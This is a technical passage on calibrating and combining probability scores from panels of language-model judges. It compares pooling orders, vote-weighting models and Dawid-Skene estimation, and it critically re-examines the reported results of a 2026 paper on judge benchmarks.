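If someone calibrates only after pooling, the map has to treat all cases with the same pooled score alike. Judge A's scores are calibrated, while judge B's 0.9 really means 0.7. Suppose a score of 0.5 from either judge means 0.5, the base rate is 0.5, and the judges' evidence is independent. Consider two answers:

| Judge A's score | Judge B's score | Raw average | Right probability |
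|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Any map applied to the average must give these answers the same probability. If they are equally common, the best choice is 0.8 for both. Calibrating B first changes the averages to 0.7 and 0.6, so a later map could give them different probabilities. More generally, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that recalibrating a pooled score can remove its miscalibration but can't recover the information lost when several scores were combined into one.

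Averaging can lose information even when each classifier is calibrated. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.7 have the same average as forecasts of 0.99 and 0.41, but if the evidence is independent and the base rate is 0.5, the correct combined probabilities are 0.845 for the first pair and 0.986 for the second.

Calibrating first can also change which answer the panel favours. Suppose three judges give 0.99, 0.25 and 0.25. The raw average is 0.497, just under one half. If all three are overconfident and need a = b = 0.5, their scores become 0.909, 0.366 and 0.366, and the average rises to 0.547. An increasing map applied after pooling never changes the order of the cases. With several classes, temperature scaling after pooling likewise keeps the top class the same (*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, 2025), but scaling before averaging can change it.

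Doing both means calibrating each member, pooling, and calibrating the result. The first step puts the members on a common scale, and the last corrects the underconfidence that averaging introduces. If the pool averages log-odds, the last step can be Platt scaling on the log-odds, which adds only two parameters. At a base rate of 0.5, the slope is K, the number of members, when their evidence is independent, and 1 when they all repeat the same evidence. For example, two independent forecasts of 0.7 have average log-odds of 0.847, and a slope of 2 raises the pooled probability from 0.7 to 0.845.

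Calibrating before or after pooling gives the same result if every classifier needs the same straight-line correction in log-odds and the pool averages log-odds. This isn't true when the pool averages probabilities.

### One regression for the whole panel

Another option is to fit all the beta maps together. Member k has the map

L(p_k) = c_k + a_k·ln s_k − b_k·ln(1−s_k)

Putting these maps into the log-odds pool gives

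L(p) = [c₁ + … + c_K − (K−1)·L(π)] + a₁·ln s₁ − b₁·ln(1−s₁) + … + a_K·ln s_K − b_K·ln(1−s_K)

Everything in the square brackets is the same for every case, so it reduces to a single constant C. The result is an ordinary logistic regression with two features per member, ln s_k and −ln(1−s_k). It has 2K weights and one constant, which makes 11 parameters for five judges. With K = 1 it is beta calibration. Five separate beta maps have 15 parameters, but their five constants appear in the combined formula only as a sum.

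The base rate needs no separate correction, because the fitted constant already includes it. The fit also doesn't have to assume that the judges provide independent evidence. If two judges always give the same score, the labels can't determine how to divide the weight between them, but they do determine the total, so the regression avoids the double counting that would result from adding two separately fitted maps.

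This regression is a form of stacking, which means fitting a model to the outputs of other models. In *Evidential joint calibration of binary SVM classifiers*, Minary, Pichon and colleagues also distinguish between calibrating classifiers one by one before merging them and calibrating all their outputs jointly.

Joint fitting makes the sign of the weights harder to interpret. In a single beta map, a negative a or b usually reflects noise. In a joint fit, a member can get a negative weight because it shares an error with a stronger member, and subtracting some of its score cancels that error. Requiring all weights to be at least 0 prevents this correction, but it makes the fit more stable and ensures that raising any member's score never lowers the panel's probability.

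### What each design costs in labels

A standard large-sample approximation gives a rough comparison. Fitting d parameters to N labelled cases by logistic regression raises the expected log-loss on new cases by about d/(2N) above the best that the same family of curves could achieve. Keeping this excess below 0.01 takes about 50 labels per parameter. For five judges and a limit of 0.01 on each fitted model, the costs are:

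| Design | Parameters | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate each, then average | 15, in five separate fits | 150 |
| Average, then calibrate once | 3 | 150 |
| Calibrate each, average, calibrate again | 18, in six fits | 300, or about 190 with cross-fitting |
| One joint regression | 11, in one fit | 550 |

Calibrating each judge needs no more labels than calibrating the average, because all five judges can score the same 150 answers. The extra work is in judging, since 150 answers need 750 scores. If each judge scored a different set of 150 answers, fitting five separate maps would take 750 labels. An ordinary joint regression would also be impossible, because it needs every judge's score for each answer.

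Calibrating twice needs more labels because the second map should be fitted to first-stage outputs for answers that were not used in the first fit. If both stages use the same answers, the first-stage outputs look better than they will on new cases, and the second map is slightly too steep. Five-fold cross-fitting solves this. With 190 answers, each first-stage fit uses about 150.

The joint regression needs the most labels, but its best achievable log-loss is at least as low as that of Platt scaling on the average of the judges' raw log-odds, because it includes that method as a special case. Setting a_k = b_k for each judge reduces it to K+1 parameters, so five judges need 6 parameters and about 300 labels. With fewer labels, a penalty can pull every weight towards 1/K, where the regression becomes an average of the log-odds plus a constant.

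### Experiments on the order of operations

Wu and Gales compared calibrating before pooling with calibrating after it, but they used temperature scaling and image classifiers, so their results are only indirect evidence about beta calibration or panels of judges. Their dataset was CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures in 100 categories. They used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for choosing temperatures and 10,000 for testing. For each of four network designs, they trained several copies and applied temperature scaling either to each copy's outputs before averaging them or to the average.

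| Network | Log-loss: none | Before | After | ECE: none | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1.974 | 1.964 | 1.929 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.670 | 0.691 | 0.685 | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.632 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.623 | 0.613 | 0.612 | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Calibrating after averaging was clearly better only for LeNet, an old and much less accurate design. For the other three networks, the error ranges for ECE overlap. Calibration worsened DenseNet-100's log-loss, probably because Wu and Gales chose the temperatures to minimise ECE.

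They also tried a more flexible map after averaging, with six temperatures for different confidence levels. It lowered the ECE further, to 1.3% for DenseNet-100 and 1.2% for Wide ResNet, but not for the other two. One slope for the whole scale isn't always enough, which is also the argument for letting a and b differ.

In one test, Wu and Gales calibrated the ensemble for each of the four designs, combined the four with fitted weights, and then calibrated the combination. This second calibration reduced the ECE from 2.2% to 1.2% and the log-loss slightly, from 0.577 to 0.570, so it helped even though the ensembles had already been calibrated.

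The better order can change when new cases differ from the calibration set. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that scaling after averaging usually gave a lower ECE on familiar images, while scaling before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted ones. This is probably because members disagree more on unfamiliar images, which makes their average less confident, and a map fitted after averaging on familiar images may reverse some of that reduction. If a panel of judges will grade new kinds of questions, this is a reason to calibrate each judge and be careful about sharpening the average.

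Recalibrating a pool can also make it worse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado combined a logistic regression and a random forest on the German Credit data, a small public dataset of loan applicants. The plain average of the two had a log-loss of 0.52, which a flexible non-decreasing map, fitted to separate labelled cases, raised to 0.75. Stacking the models with a logistic regression also gave 0.52, and the same kind of map raised that to 0.63. They attribute such increases to estimating the map from limited data. A curve with two or three parameters would be less prone to this problem, but they didn't test one.

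### Experiments on the pooling rule

Lichtendahl and colleagues compared pooling rules on two much larger datasets. One has 1,056,724 mortgages that the lender Fannie Mae acquired in 2007, of which 8.5% defaulted. The other has 72,983 used cars bought by the retailer Carvana, of which 12.3% were defective. They trained a regularised logistic regression, a random forest and the boosted-tree program xgboost, and fitted each pool to predictions for cases that the three models had not seen. These are the log-losses on held-out cases:

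| Method | Mortgages | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| xgboost alone | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Average with fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Beta-transformed linear pool | 0.2359 | 0.2953 |
| Log-odds pool with a fitted multiplier | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |

The equal-weight average did worse than its best member on both datasets. With fitted weights it no longer did, and pooling log-odds was very slightly better still. The paper's own method, which pools on a scale with an adjustable shape, scored 0.2327 and 0.2925. Its small lead may come partly from selection, because the shape was chosen to give the lowest loss on the held-out cases.

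The beta-transformed pool did worse than the average with fitted weights on both datasets, which is strange because it includes that average as a special case (α = β = 1). With about a million mortgages, a full fit should do at least about as well. The result suggests that the fitting procedure restricted or missed the best parameters, so it is weak evidence against the method itself.

Pooling can also add information about the outcomes that recalibrating a single forecaster can't, because it brings in a second model's forecasts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) tested pairs of weaker language models as forecasters, combining each pair's forecasts with learned linear weights. The control was the single forecaster with the lowest Brier score on the test questions after Platt scaling on the log-odds. Choosing it on the test questions favours the control, but the best pair still beat it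 in most of the 16 comparison groups.

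## From judge verdicts to one probability

Every pooling rule needs a number between 0 and 1 from each judge, but a language-model judge produces text. Depending on the prompt, that text is a choice between two answers, a grade, a verdict with a stated confidence, or a single word such as "yes". Each can become a score:

| Output | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between answers A and B | "B" | 0 for "A is better" |
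| The same choice, repeated | "A" in 7 of 10 runs | 0.7 for "A is better" |
| Choice with stated confidence | "B, 80% sure" | 0.2 for "A is better" |
| Grade from 1 to 10 | 7 | (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65 |
| Token probabilities | "Yes" 0.60, "No" 0.15 | 0.60/0.75 = 0.80 |

Token probabilities are the probabilities that a language model computes for each possible next word, or piece of a word, before writing it. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula in the last row, which ignores any probability given to other words. These numbers aren't available for some models. The judge can be run repeatedly instead, but this is expensive. Radharapu and colleagues got their best results from ten runs. With ten runs, the score can only be a multiple of 0.1, and if all the runs agree, it is exactly 0 or 1 and has to be clipped before beta calibration.

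The share of repeated runs that agree with the majority verdict isn't always better calibrated than stated confidence. On pairs of answers that people had compared, Radharapu and colleagues found that Qwen 32B had an ECE of 0.194 with stated confidence and 0.065 with the majority's share of ten runs. For Llama 70B, stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.121 compared with 0.223.

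The shape of the correction also varies. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the probabilities from a judge trained for the task needed only temperature scaling, with a temperature of 1.75. This is a beta map with a = b = 0.57 and c = 0, which turns 0.95 into 0.84. Stated confidence can need more than temperature scaling. In a question-answering test in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a small Llama model had an ECE of 0.568, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.302 and Platt scaling to 0.008. Platt scaling probably did better because most answers were wrong, and the constant in either version of it can move a confidence of 0.9 below 0.5, which temperature scaling can't do.

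### Comparisons and the order of the answers

A judge's choice between two answers can depend on which comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% from the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. A common remedy is to run the judge in both orders and average the scores. If answer A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its final score is 0.75.

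Averaging over both orders also limits what beta calibration can add. If the labels A and B are arbitrary, swapping them must turn a score s into 1−s and a probability p into 1−p. A beta curve has this symmetry only if a = b and c = 0, which makes it temperature scaling. The other two parameters are more useful when a judge assesses one answer at a time, because correct and incorrect answers aren't interchangeable.

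### Using the whole distribution of grades

A judge assigns a probability to every possible grade, but its text shows only one grade, usually the most likely. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the most likely grade with the mean of the distribution. In its illustration, two answers tie because 5 is the most likely grade for both, but the first has a higher mean grade, 3.84 compared with 3.31.

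They tested GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using several kinds of prompt and two benchmarks of human preferences. The mean predicted the preferred answer more accurately in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o graded answers one at a time from 1 to 9, without writing out its reasoning, the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and lowered the squared error of the resulting preferences from 0.118 to 0.102.

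Ties explain nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The most likely grades were equal for 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half right. The mean was right on 72% of those pairs, which adds 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 percentage points.

Written reasoning reduces this advantage because it largely determines the grade before the model writes it, which narrows the distribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. With mean grades, prompts without reasoning did better than prompts with it in 30 of 40 cases. All four models date from 2024, so this is only weak evidence about newer judges that reason at length.

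A mean grade still needs to be calibrated before it can be used as a probability. A mean of 7.2 out of 10 becomes a score of 0.67, but perhaps only 40% of answers with that score are correct. Beta calibration suits these scores because they take many values, and low and high grades may need different corrections.

### Why one yes-or-no judge doesn't need a curve

A judge that outputs only yes or no gives a calibration map two possible inputs, so the map consists of two probabilities. Suppose people have labelled 100 answers as correct and 100 as incorrect. The judge outputs yes for 95 of the correct answers and 40 of the incorrect ones. Of its 135 yeses, 95 are for correct answers, so a yes maps to a 0.70 probability that the answer is correct. Of its 65 noes, 5 are for correct answers, so a no maps to a probability of 0.08.

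Beta calibration can reproduce them but can't improve on them. If we code yes as 0.9 and no as 0.1, every curve with a + b = 1.52 and a suitable c fits both perfectly. One has a = 1.52 and b = 0, and another has a = 0 and b = 1.52. The curves differ only at scores the judge never gives, so we can't tell from the labels which is right.

Three yes-or-no judges can vote in eight ways. If their votes carry different weights, the pooled score can take eight values, which is enough to estimate a curve with three parameters.

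### Weighing votes by accuracy

The simplest way to weight votes is the one-coin model. It assumes that judge k is right with a fixed probability r_k, whether the correct verdict is yes or no, and that judges err independently. If the answer is correct, the judge says yes with probability r_k. If it is incorrect, the judge says yes with probability 1 − r_k. A yes therefore multiplies the odds by r_k/(1−r_k), and a no divides them by the same number. In log-odds, with π as the base rate,

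L(p) = L(π) + v₁ · ln(r₁/(1−r₁)) + … + v_K · ln(r_K/(1−r_K))

Here v_k is +1 for a yes and −1 for a no. A judge with accuracy 0.5 has weight 0, and a judge with accuracy below 0.5 has a negative weight, which reverses its vote.

Suppose half of all answers are correct, and judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 vote yes, no and no:

| Accuracy | Vote | Factor for the odds | Change in log-odds |
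|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | +2.20 |
| 0.6 | No | 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 | −0.41 |
| 0.3 | No | 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 | +0.85 |

The odds are 9 × 2/3 × 7/3 = 14, so the probability that the answer is correct is 14/15, or 0.933. A majority vote would have rejected the answer. Without the judge that is usually wrong, the odds would be 6 and the probability 0.857.

The two weaker judges' weights add up to 1.25, which is less than the best judge's 2.20, so the panel's decision always matches the best judge's and is right 90% of the time. The weaker judges still affect the probability. When the best judge says yes, and after the weakest judge's vote is reversed, the probability ranges from 0.72 if both weaker judges disagree to 0.97 if both agree. Discarding weak judges can therefore make the probabilities worse even if accuracy stays the same.

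Li proves that, under the one-coin model, a judge who is right 30% of the time is exactly as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, but in practice recommends removing judges that are reliably below chance. This is sensible if the cause might be a software fault, such as a program that confuses A with B, because reversing the judge's votes would give wrong answers once the fault was fixed.

The pooled 0.933 is too extreme if the judges share errors. Suppose fitting a beta map to the pooled scores of labelled answers gives a = b = 0.5 and c = 0. This map takes the square root of the odds, which reduces them from 14 to √14 = 3.74, and the probability falls to 3.74/4.74 = 0.789.

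### Separate error rates for yes and no

Real judges often make one kind of mistake much more than the other, which the one-coin model can't represent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge with two numbers. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and specificity is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. We can estimate sensitivity from labelled correct answers and specificity from labelled incorrect ones.

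The yes-or-no judge above has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6. It is right on 77.5% of a set in which half the answers are correct, and the one-coin model would use only that number:

| Model of the judge | A yes multiplies the odds by | A no multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.6 | 0.95/0.40 = 2.4 | 0.05/0.60 = 0.083 |
| One accuracy, 0.775 | 0.775/0.225 = 3.4 | 0.225/0.775 = 0.29 |

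A no from this judge divides the odds by 12, which is strong evidence that the answer is incorrect. A yes is weak evidence because the judge also accepts 40% of incorrect answers. The one-coin model overstates the strength of a yes and understates that of a no. To pool judges, we add the logarithm of each judge's factor to the log-odds, as before.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found much more lopsided judges when it tested 14 language models on feedback for 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything.

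For such a judge, a yes multiplies the odds by 1.28 and a no by 0.16. With a base rate of 92.5%, a yes raises the probability only to 94%, and a no lowers it only to 66%. Under a one-coin model with an accuracy of 91%, a yes would raise the probability to 99%.

One no from this judge outweighs seven yeses. If all 14 judges had these error rates and erred independently, three noes would be enough to make the feedback more likely invalid than valid. Jain and colleagues found by trial that a similar rule, rejecting an item when at least four judges voted no, was the best voting rule for estimating the share of valid feedback. After they repaired missing verdicts, the rule's largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. A regression that estimated both error rates for each judge reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

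Newer models also differ in strictness. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of a set of assertions, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. These figures are inconsistent with the one-coin model unless at least one judge is worse than chance. Under that model, every better-than-chance judge passes more than half of the assertions if most should pass, and fewer than half if most should fail.

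The two error rates also help when the base rate changes. Lee and colleagues use a classical formula to estimate the base rate from the share of yeses:

π = (share of yeses + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge above says yes to 62% of a new set of answers, the estimated prior probability is (0.62 + 0.6 − 1)/0.55 = 0.40. The prior odds are then 0.4/0.6, and a yes gives a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.70.

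This calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same, but they may change if the new answers come from a different model. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that using one set of error rates for two models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence.

### Estimating error rates without labels

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate judges' error rates from their disagreements alone. It assumes that judges err independently once we know whether the answer is correct. For yes-or-no verdicts, the steps are:

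1. Start with a guess for each answer, such as the share of judges that said yes.
2. Treat these guesses as the probabilities that the answers are correct, and compute the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity from them.
3. Use those error rates and Bayes' rule to compute new probabilities for the answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three judges vote on 100 answers. All say yes to 40 and no to another 40. On 10 more, judges A and B say yes and C says no, and on the last 10 the votes are reversed. An answer that only C rejects starts with a probability of 2/3. In the first round, A and B each get a sensitivity and specificity of 0.933, while C gets 0.867 for both. The odds for that answer become 14 × 14/6.5 = 30, or a probability of 0.968. With more rounds, the estimated accuracies approach 100% for A and B and 80% for C.

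This is right if A and B agree because both are accurate. If they agree because they make the same mistakes, the method gives the same result, which is then badly overconfident. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) warn in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that language-model judges often violate the independence assumption.

The method generally needs at least three judges. Three yes-or-no judges have eight possible voting patterns, which give seven independent frequencies. This matches the number of unknowns, which are two error rates per judge and the base rate. Two judges give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two language models as judges and used 400 human labels to set the starting values.

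Even with three judges, the model fits the votes equally well if we swap "correct" and "incorrect" throughout. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the version that agrees better with the majority vote. This choice assumes the majority is usually right.

The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of grades a judge can give. *AGORA* (2026) notes that with K grades, each judge has K(K−1) free probabilities, which is 90 for a ten-point scale. *Who can we trust?* (2026) offers a simpler label-free method for judges that give probabilities in pairwise comparisons. It estimates one reliability number per judge while ranking the answers, which partly serves the same purpose as temperature scaling.

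In tests by Sun and colleagues with small language models, Dawid–Skene did better than majority voting on all three tasks. Its probabilities can still be miscalibrated, so they are worth checking against some labels. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) applied the method to four automated readers of grant descriptions, then recalibrated its output on a sample labelled by people. A more elaborate model that also used the text did not detectably improve log-loss weighted by grant size.

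### Li's pipeline

Li combines weighted votes with calibration in four steps. The panel compares pairs of answers, and a set of labelled comparisons gives the better answer in each pair.

1. **Pool the votes.** For each judge, count the labelled comparisons it got right and wrong, add 1 to both counts and divide the first by the second. A vote for answer A multiplies the odds by this ratio, and a vote for B divides them by it. Skip missing verdicts.
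2. **Correct scale and shift.** Fit a line that turns the pooled log-odds into corrected log-odds. This is Platt scaling on the log-odds.
3. **Apply beta calibration.** Fit the three-parameter curve with the penalty that pulls it towards the identity.
4. **Form prediction sets, if needed.** Report every outcome that remains plausible at a chosen error rate.

Adding 1 to each count keeps a judge with few labels from getting an extreme weight. A judge that was right on all ten of its labelled comparisons gets a factor of 11 instead of infinity. In the earlier panel, the judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 voted yes, no and no. With ten labels per judge, their votes would get factors of 10/2, 5/7 and 8/4, and the pooled probability would be 0.877 instead of 0.933. With 100 labels per judge, it would be 0.927.

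The pooling formula leaves out the base rate, so it assumes A and B are equally likely to be better. It also gives each judge one accuracy instead of two error rates. Li treats Dawid–Skene, which can estimate both rates, as an alternative for this step.

Beta calibration already includes the scale-and-shift correction as the case a = b. A separate correction may still be useful because it can include features of the comparison that a beta curve can't use, such as its topic or how much the judges agree. It also moves the pooled score closer to the right scale before the beta step, where the penalty limits large changes.

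If the labels A and B are arbitrary, the right calibration curve is symmetric, and beta calibration should add little to temperature scaling. But Li reports very large gains from beta calibration on four benchmarks.

The prediction sets come from split conformal prediction, which needs labelled comparisons that were not used in the earlier steps. For each of these, the method computes 1 minus the probability that the pipeline gave to the true outcome. With 99 comparisons and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest of these numbers. If the cutoff is 0.7, the prediction set for a new comparison contains every outcome with a probability of at least 0.3. A probability of 0.789 for A gives a set containing only A. A probability of 0.6 for A gives a set containing both outcomes, which means that the panel's verdicts aren't enough to choose between them.

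If new comparisons resemble the labelled ones, the sets contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average. That rate isn't guaranteed for each kind of comparison, so the sets could miss the true outcome more often on hard questions.

### Calibrating each judge's grades

Two recent panels use isotonic regression to calibrate each judge's grades before combining them. One is the jury system in *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to Li's pipeline. For each text, the system predicts which of ten language models will grade it most reliably and averages their grades. The standard version averages raw grades, and the system calibrates them first only in a supplementary test.

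That test had mixed results. It measured agreement with human grades using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Calibration raised the jury's agreement from 0.67 to 0.69 when checking whether answers stuck to their sources, but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.46 when judging the completeness of summaries. On one set of summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.54 because calibration had turned many grades of 5 into 4. For some weak judges, calibration turned every grade into the same number.

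Kendall's tau depends only on order, so it can't show whether the calibrated grades are closer to the human ones. The ties that isotonic regression creates do affect it. Beta calibration would normally avoid these ties, but it needs yes-or-no labels, while isotonic regression can also be fitted to human grades.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) includes calibration in its main analysis. A jury of three language models graded diagnoses on four scales, and a separate isotonic map was fitted for each model and scale using 330 expert evaluations. The raw grades were stricter than the experts'. After calibration, the average difference from the experts was zero by construction, and the three judges agreed more closely. The gap between the best and worst diagnostic systems also shrank, from 29% to 13%. Some of this shrinkage is expected with noisy judges, because a calibrated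 grade estimates the experts' average grade, and that estimate moves closer to the overall mean as the judge's grade becomes less informative.

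## A 2026 test on four judge benchmarks, and a check of its numbers

People who build panels of judges often test many candidates and keep only the few most accurate. Li's *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, from May 2026, argues against this, claiming that after beta calibration, a full panel gives better probabilities than its most accurate members do. The paper is the most direct published evidence for using beta calibration on panels of judges. However, its tables suggest that nearly all the labels were the same. If so, a forecast made without the judges would have beaten both the full panel and the selected one.

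### The benchmarks and the panels

Li used four public benchmarks for testing judges. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one in each pair. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 2,985 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder format, in which most of the 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones. LLMBar, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), has 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the instructions.

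| Benchmark | Items | Judges in Li's panel |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38: 32 from the benchmark, 6 added |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104: 100 from the benchmark, 4 added |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174, all from the benchmark |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53: 44 from the benchmark, 9 added |

Most of the judges in the two RewardBench panels are reward models, which are trained to score the quality of each answer. RewardBench also includes all 419 LLMBar pairs, so agreement between results on the two benchmarks is weaker confirmation than it looks.

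Li split each benchmark randomly in half 100 times, fitted the pipeline on the calibration half and tested it on the other. Li mainly compared the full panel with the three, five or ten judges that were most accurate on the calibration half. In both cases, the pipeline weighted the votes using the one-coin model and then applied beta calibration.

### The reported results

These are the log-losses on the held-out halves:

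| Benchmark | Full panel, uncalibrated | Top five, uncalibrated | Full panel, calibrated | Top five, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 1.218 | 0.583 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 0.411 | 0.214 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1.454 | 0.679 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

Before calibration, the top five judges do much better than the full panel, because adding up the votes of dozens of judges as if they erred independently makes the panel badly overconfident. After calibration, the full panel is ahead on all three benchmarks. It also beats the top five on LLMBar, by about 0.003, although the top ten do very slightly better there.

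Li tested this result in several ways. The 38 JudgeBench judges come from nine families, such as OpenAI's models or Meta's. Keeping only the best judge from each family raised the log-loss from 0.0157 to 0.0185. Building a panel one judge at a time did worse than using the full panel on every benchmark. Removing judges one at a time did about as well as keeping them all, but usually kept most of them, an average of 26.5 out of 38 on JudgeBench.

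The size of the calibrated losses is more surprising than their order. A log-loss of 0.006 corresponds to giving the true outcome a probability of 99.4%, but on JudgeBench the weighted votes of the full panel picked the right answer only 74% of the time.

### Why more judges can't hurt in theory

Li proves that, with perfect knowledge, adding judges never raises the lowest achievable log-loss or Brier score. Let S be a set of judges, T a larger set that includes S, and X_S and X_T their verdicts. The lowest achievable log-loss from the verdicts of S is the conditional entropy H(Y | X_S), which measures how uncertain the outcome Y remains once those verdicts are known. The difference between the two panels is

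H(Y | X_S) − H(Y | X_T) = I(Y; X_T | X_S) ≥ 0

The right-hand side is the information about Y that the extra judges add to what S already provides. It can't be negative, because a forecaster who sees the extra verdicts can always ignore them.

"Perfect knowledge" here means knowing how often each combination of votes goes with each outcome. Thirty-eight yes-or-no votes can combine in about 275 billion ways, and half of JudgeBench is only 175 items, too few to estimate those frequencies, so any practical method has to summarise the votes. The theorem doesn't cover a panel whose votes have already been reduced to one number.

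For example, take three independent judges who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, with both outcomes equally likely. The best judge's verdict, once calibrated, has an expected log-loss of 0.33. The calibrated vote share has an expected log-loss of 0.46, because a two-to-one vote doesn't show which side the best judge took. Weighting the votes preserves that information, but the weights have to be estimated, and weights based on accuracy alone don't account for shared errors.

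Li's other main theorem does assume that judges err independently. If judge k is right with probability r_k and both outcomes are equally likely, the best weighted vote is wrong with probability at most

½ · √(1 − (2r₁ − 1)²) · … · √(1 − (2r_K − 1)²)

With 38 judges who are each right 65% of the time, this bound is 8%, but Li's weighted panel on JudgeBench was wrong 26% of the time. The likely reason is that judges often make the same errors, so the theorem is little help in estimating how much a real panel gains from its 38th judge.

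### From 70% to 100% accuracy

One of Li's appendix tables compares the accuracy of an uncalibrated majority vote with its accuracy after beta calibration of the vote share. On held-out items, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 100% on JudgeBench and from 90.2% to 100% on RewardBench.

Calibration shouldn't be able to do this. Its only input here is the share of judges voting for an outcome, and a non-decreasing map can only move the cut-off above which the panel predicts that outcome. If a or b is negative, the curve can bend back and create a second cut-off, but no more than that. There are two ways for accuracy to reach 100%:

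- **A biased panel.** Both outcomes are common, and some cut-off other than one half separates them almost perfectly.
- **A single label.** Nearly all the labels are the same, so the calibrated panel can be right by always predicting that label.

On JudgeBench, the majority was wrong on about 104 of the 350 pairs. For one new cut-off to correct all of those errors, they would have to be in the same direction, such as always choosing answer A when B was better. That bias would be very strange, because the labels A and B are arbitrary and Tan and colleagues had their judges assess each pair in both orders. The panel would also need similarly convenient biases on the other benchmarks.

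The way Li coded the verdicts could result in a single label. Li showed the added judges the two answers in random order and, according to the appendix, scored each verdict as correct if it matched the right side. If the pipeline used these scores, with 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, the "vote share" would be the share of judges who were right and the label would always be 1, so the calibration map would learn only to predict 1.

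The benchmarks' scoring rules lead to the same coding. In RewardBench, a reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Most RewardBench 2 prompts have four answers, so the verdict is usually right or wrong rather than A or B. In JudgeBench, a judge that prefers a different answer when the order changes is counted as incorrect, although its two verdicts together favor neither answer.

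### Which explanation fits the tables

The strongest evidence is Li's description of how the forecasts are spread across 15 bins from 0 to 1. The uncalibrated forecasts fall in all 15 bins, but after beta calibration the weighted panel's forecasts fall in only three, all above 0.8. If both outcomes were common and the panel was almost always right, many forecasts would have to be close to 0. The description fits a panel that gives every item a high probability of the same outcome.

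The uncalibrated forecasts also support this. In one bin, the average vote share differs from the observed share of positive labels by 0.96. A gap that large would occur if the lowest bin held a single item, labeled 1, that almost every judge got wrong.

The two most flexible methods, isotonic regression and beta calibration without a penalty, both had a log-loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks. This is the lowest possible loss, because Li clips forecasts at 0.999 and −ln 0.999 is 0.001. Li attributes it to overfitting and warns readers not to use these methods. But overfitting produces a low loss on the calibration half and a higher one on the held-out half, where a single confident mistake among 175 items would add 0.04 to the average. If these are held-out losses, as in the rest of the table, overfitting can't explain them. With a single label, both methods would learn to predict 1, which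 would produce this loss.

Li's penalty keeps the regularised curve from reaching that floor, and we can calculate by how much it falls short. If every label is 1 and every item has a vote share of 0.7, the curve that minimises the average log-loss plus the penalty has a = 0.88, b = 2.59 and c = 1.23. It gives each item a probability of 0.983, for a log-loss of 0.018. If instead half the items have a vote share of 0.5 and the other half 0.9, the log-loss is 0.022.

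| Calibrated vote share | Log-loss |
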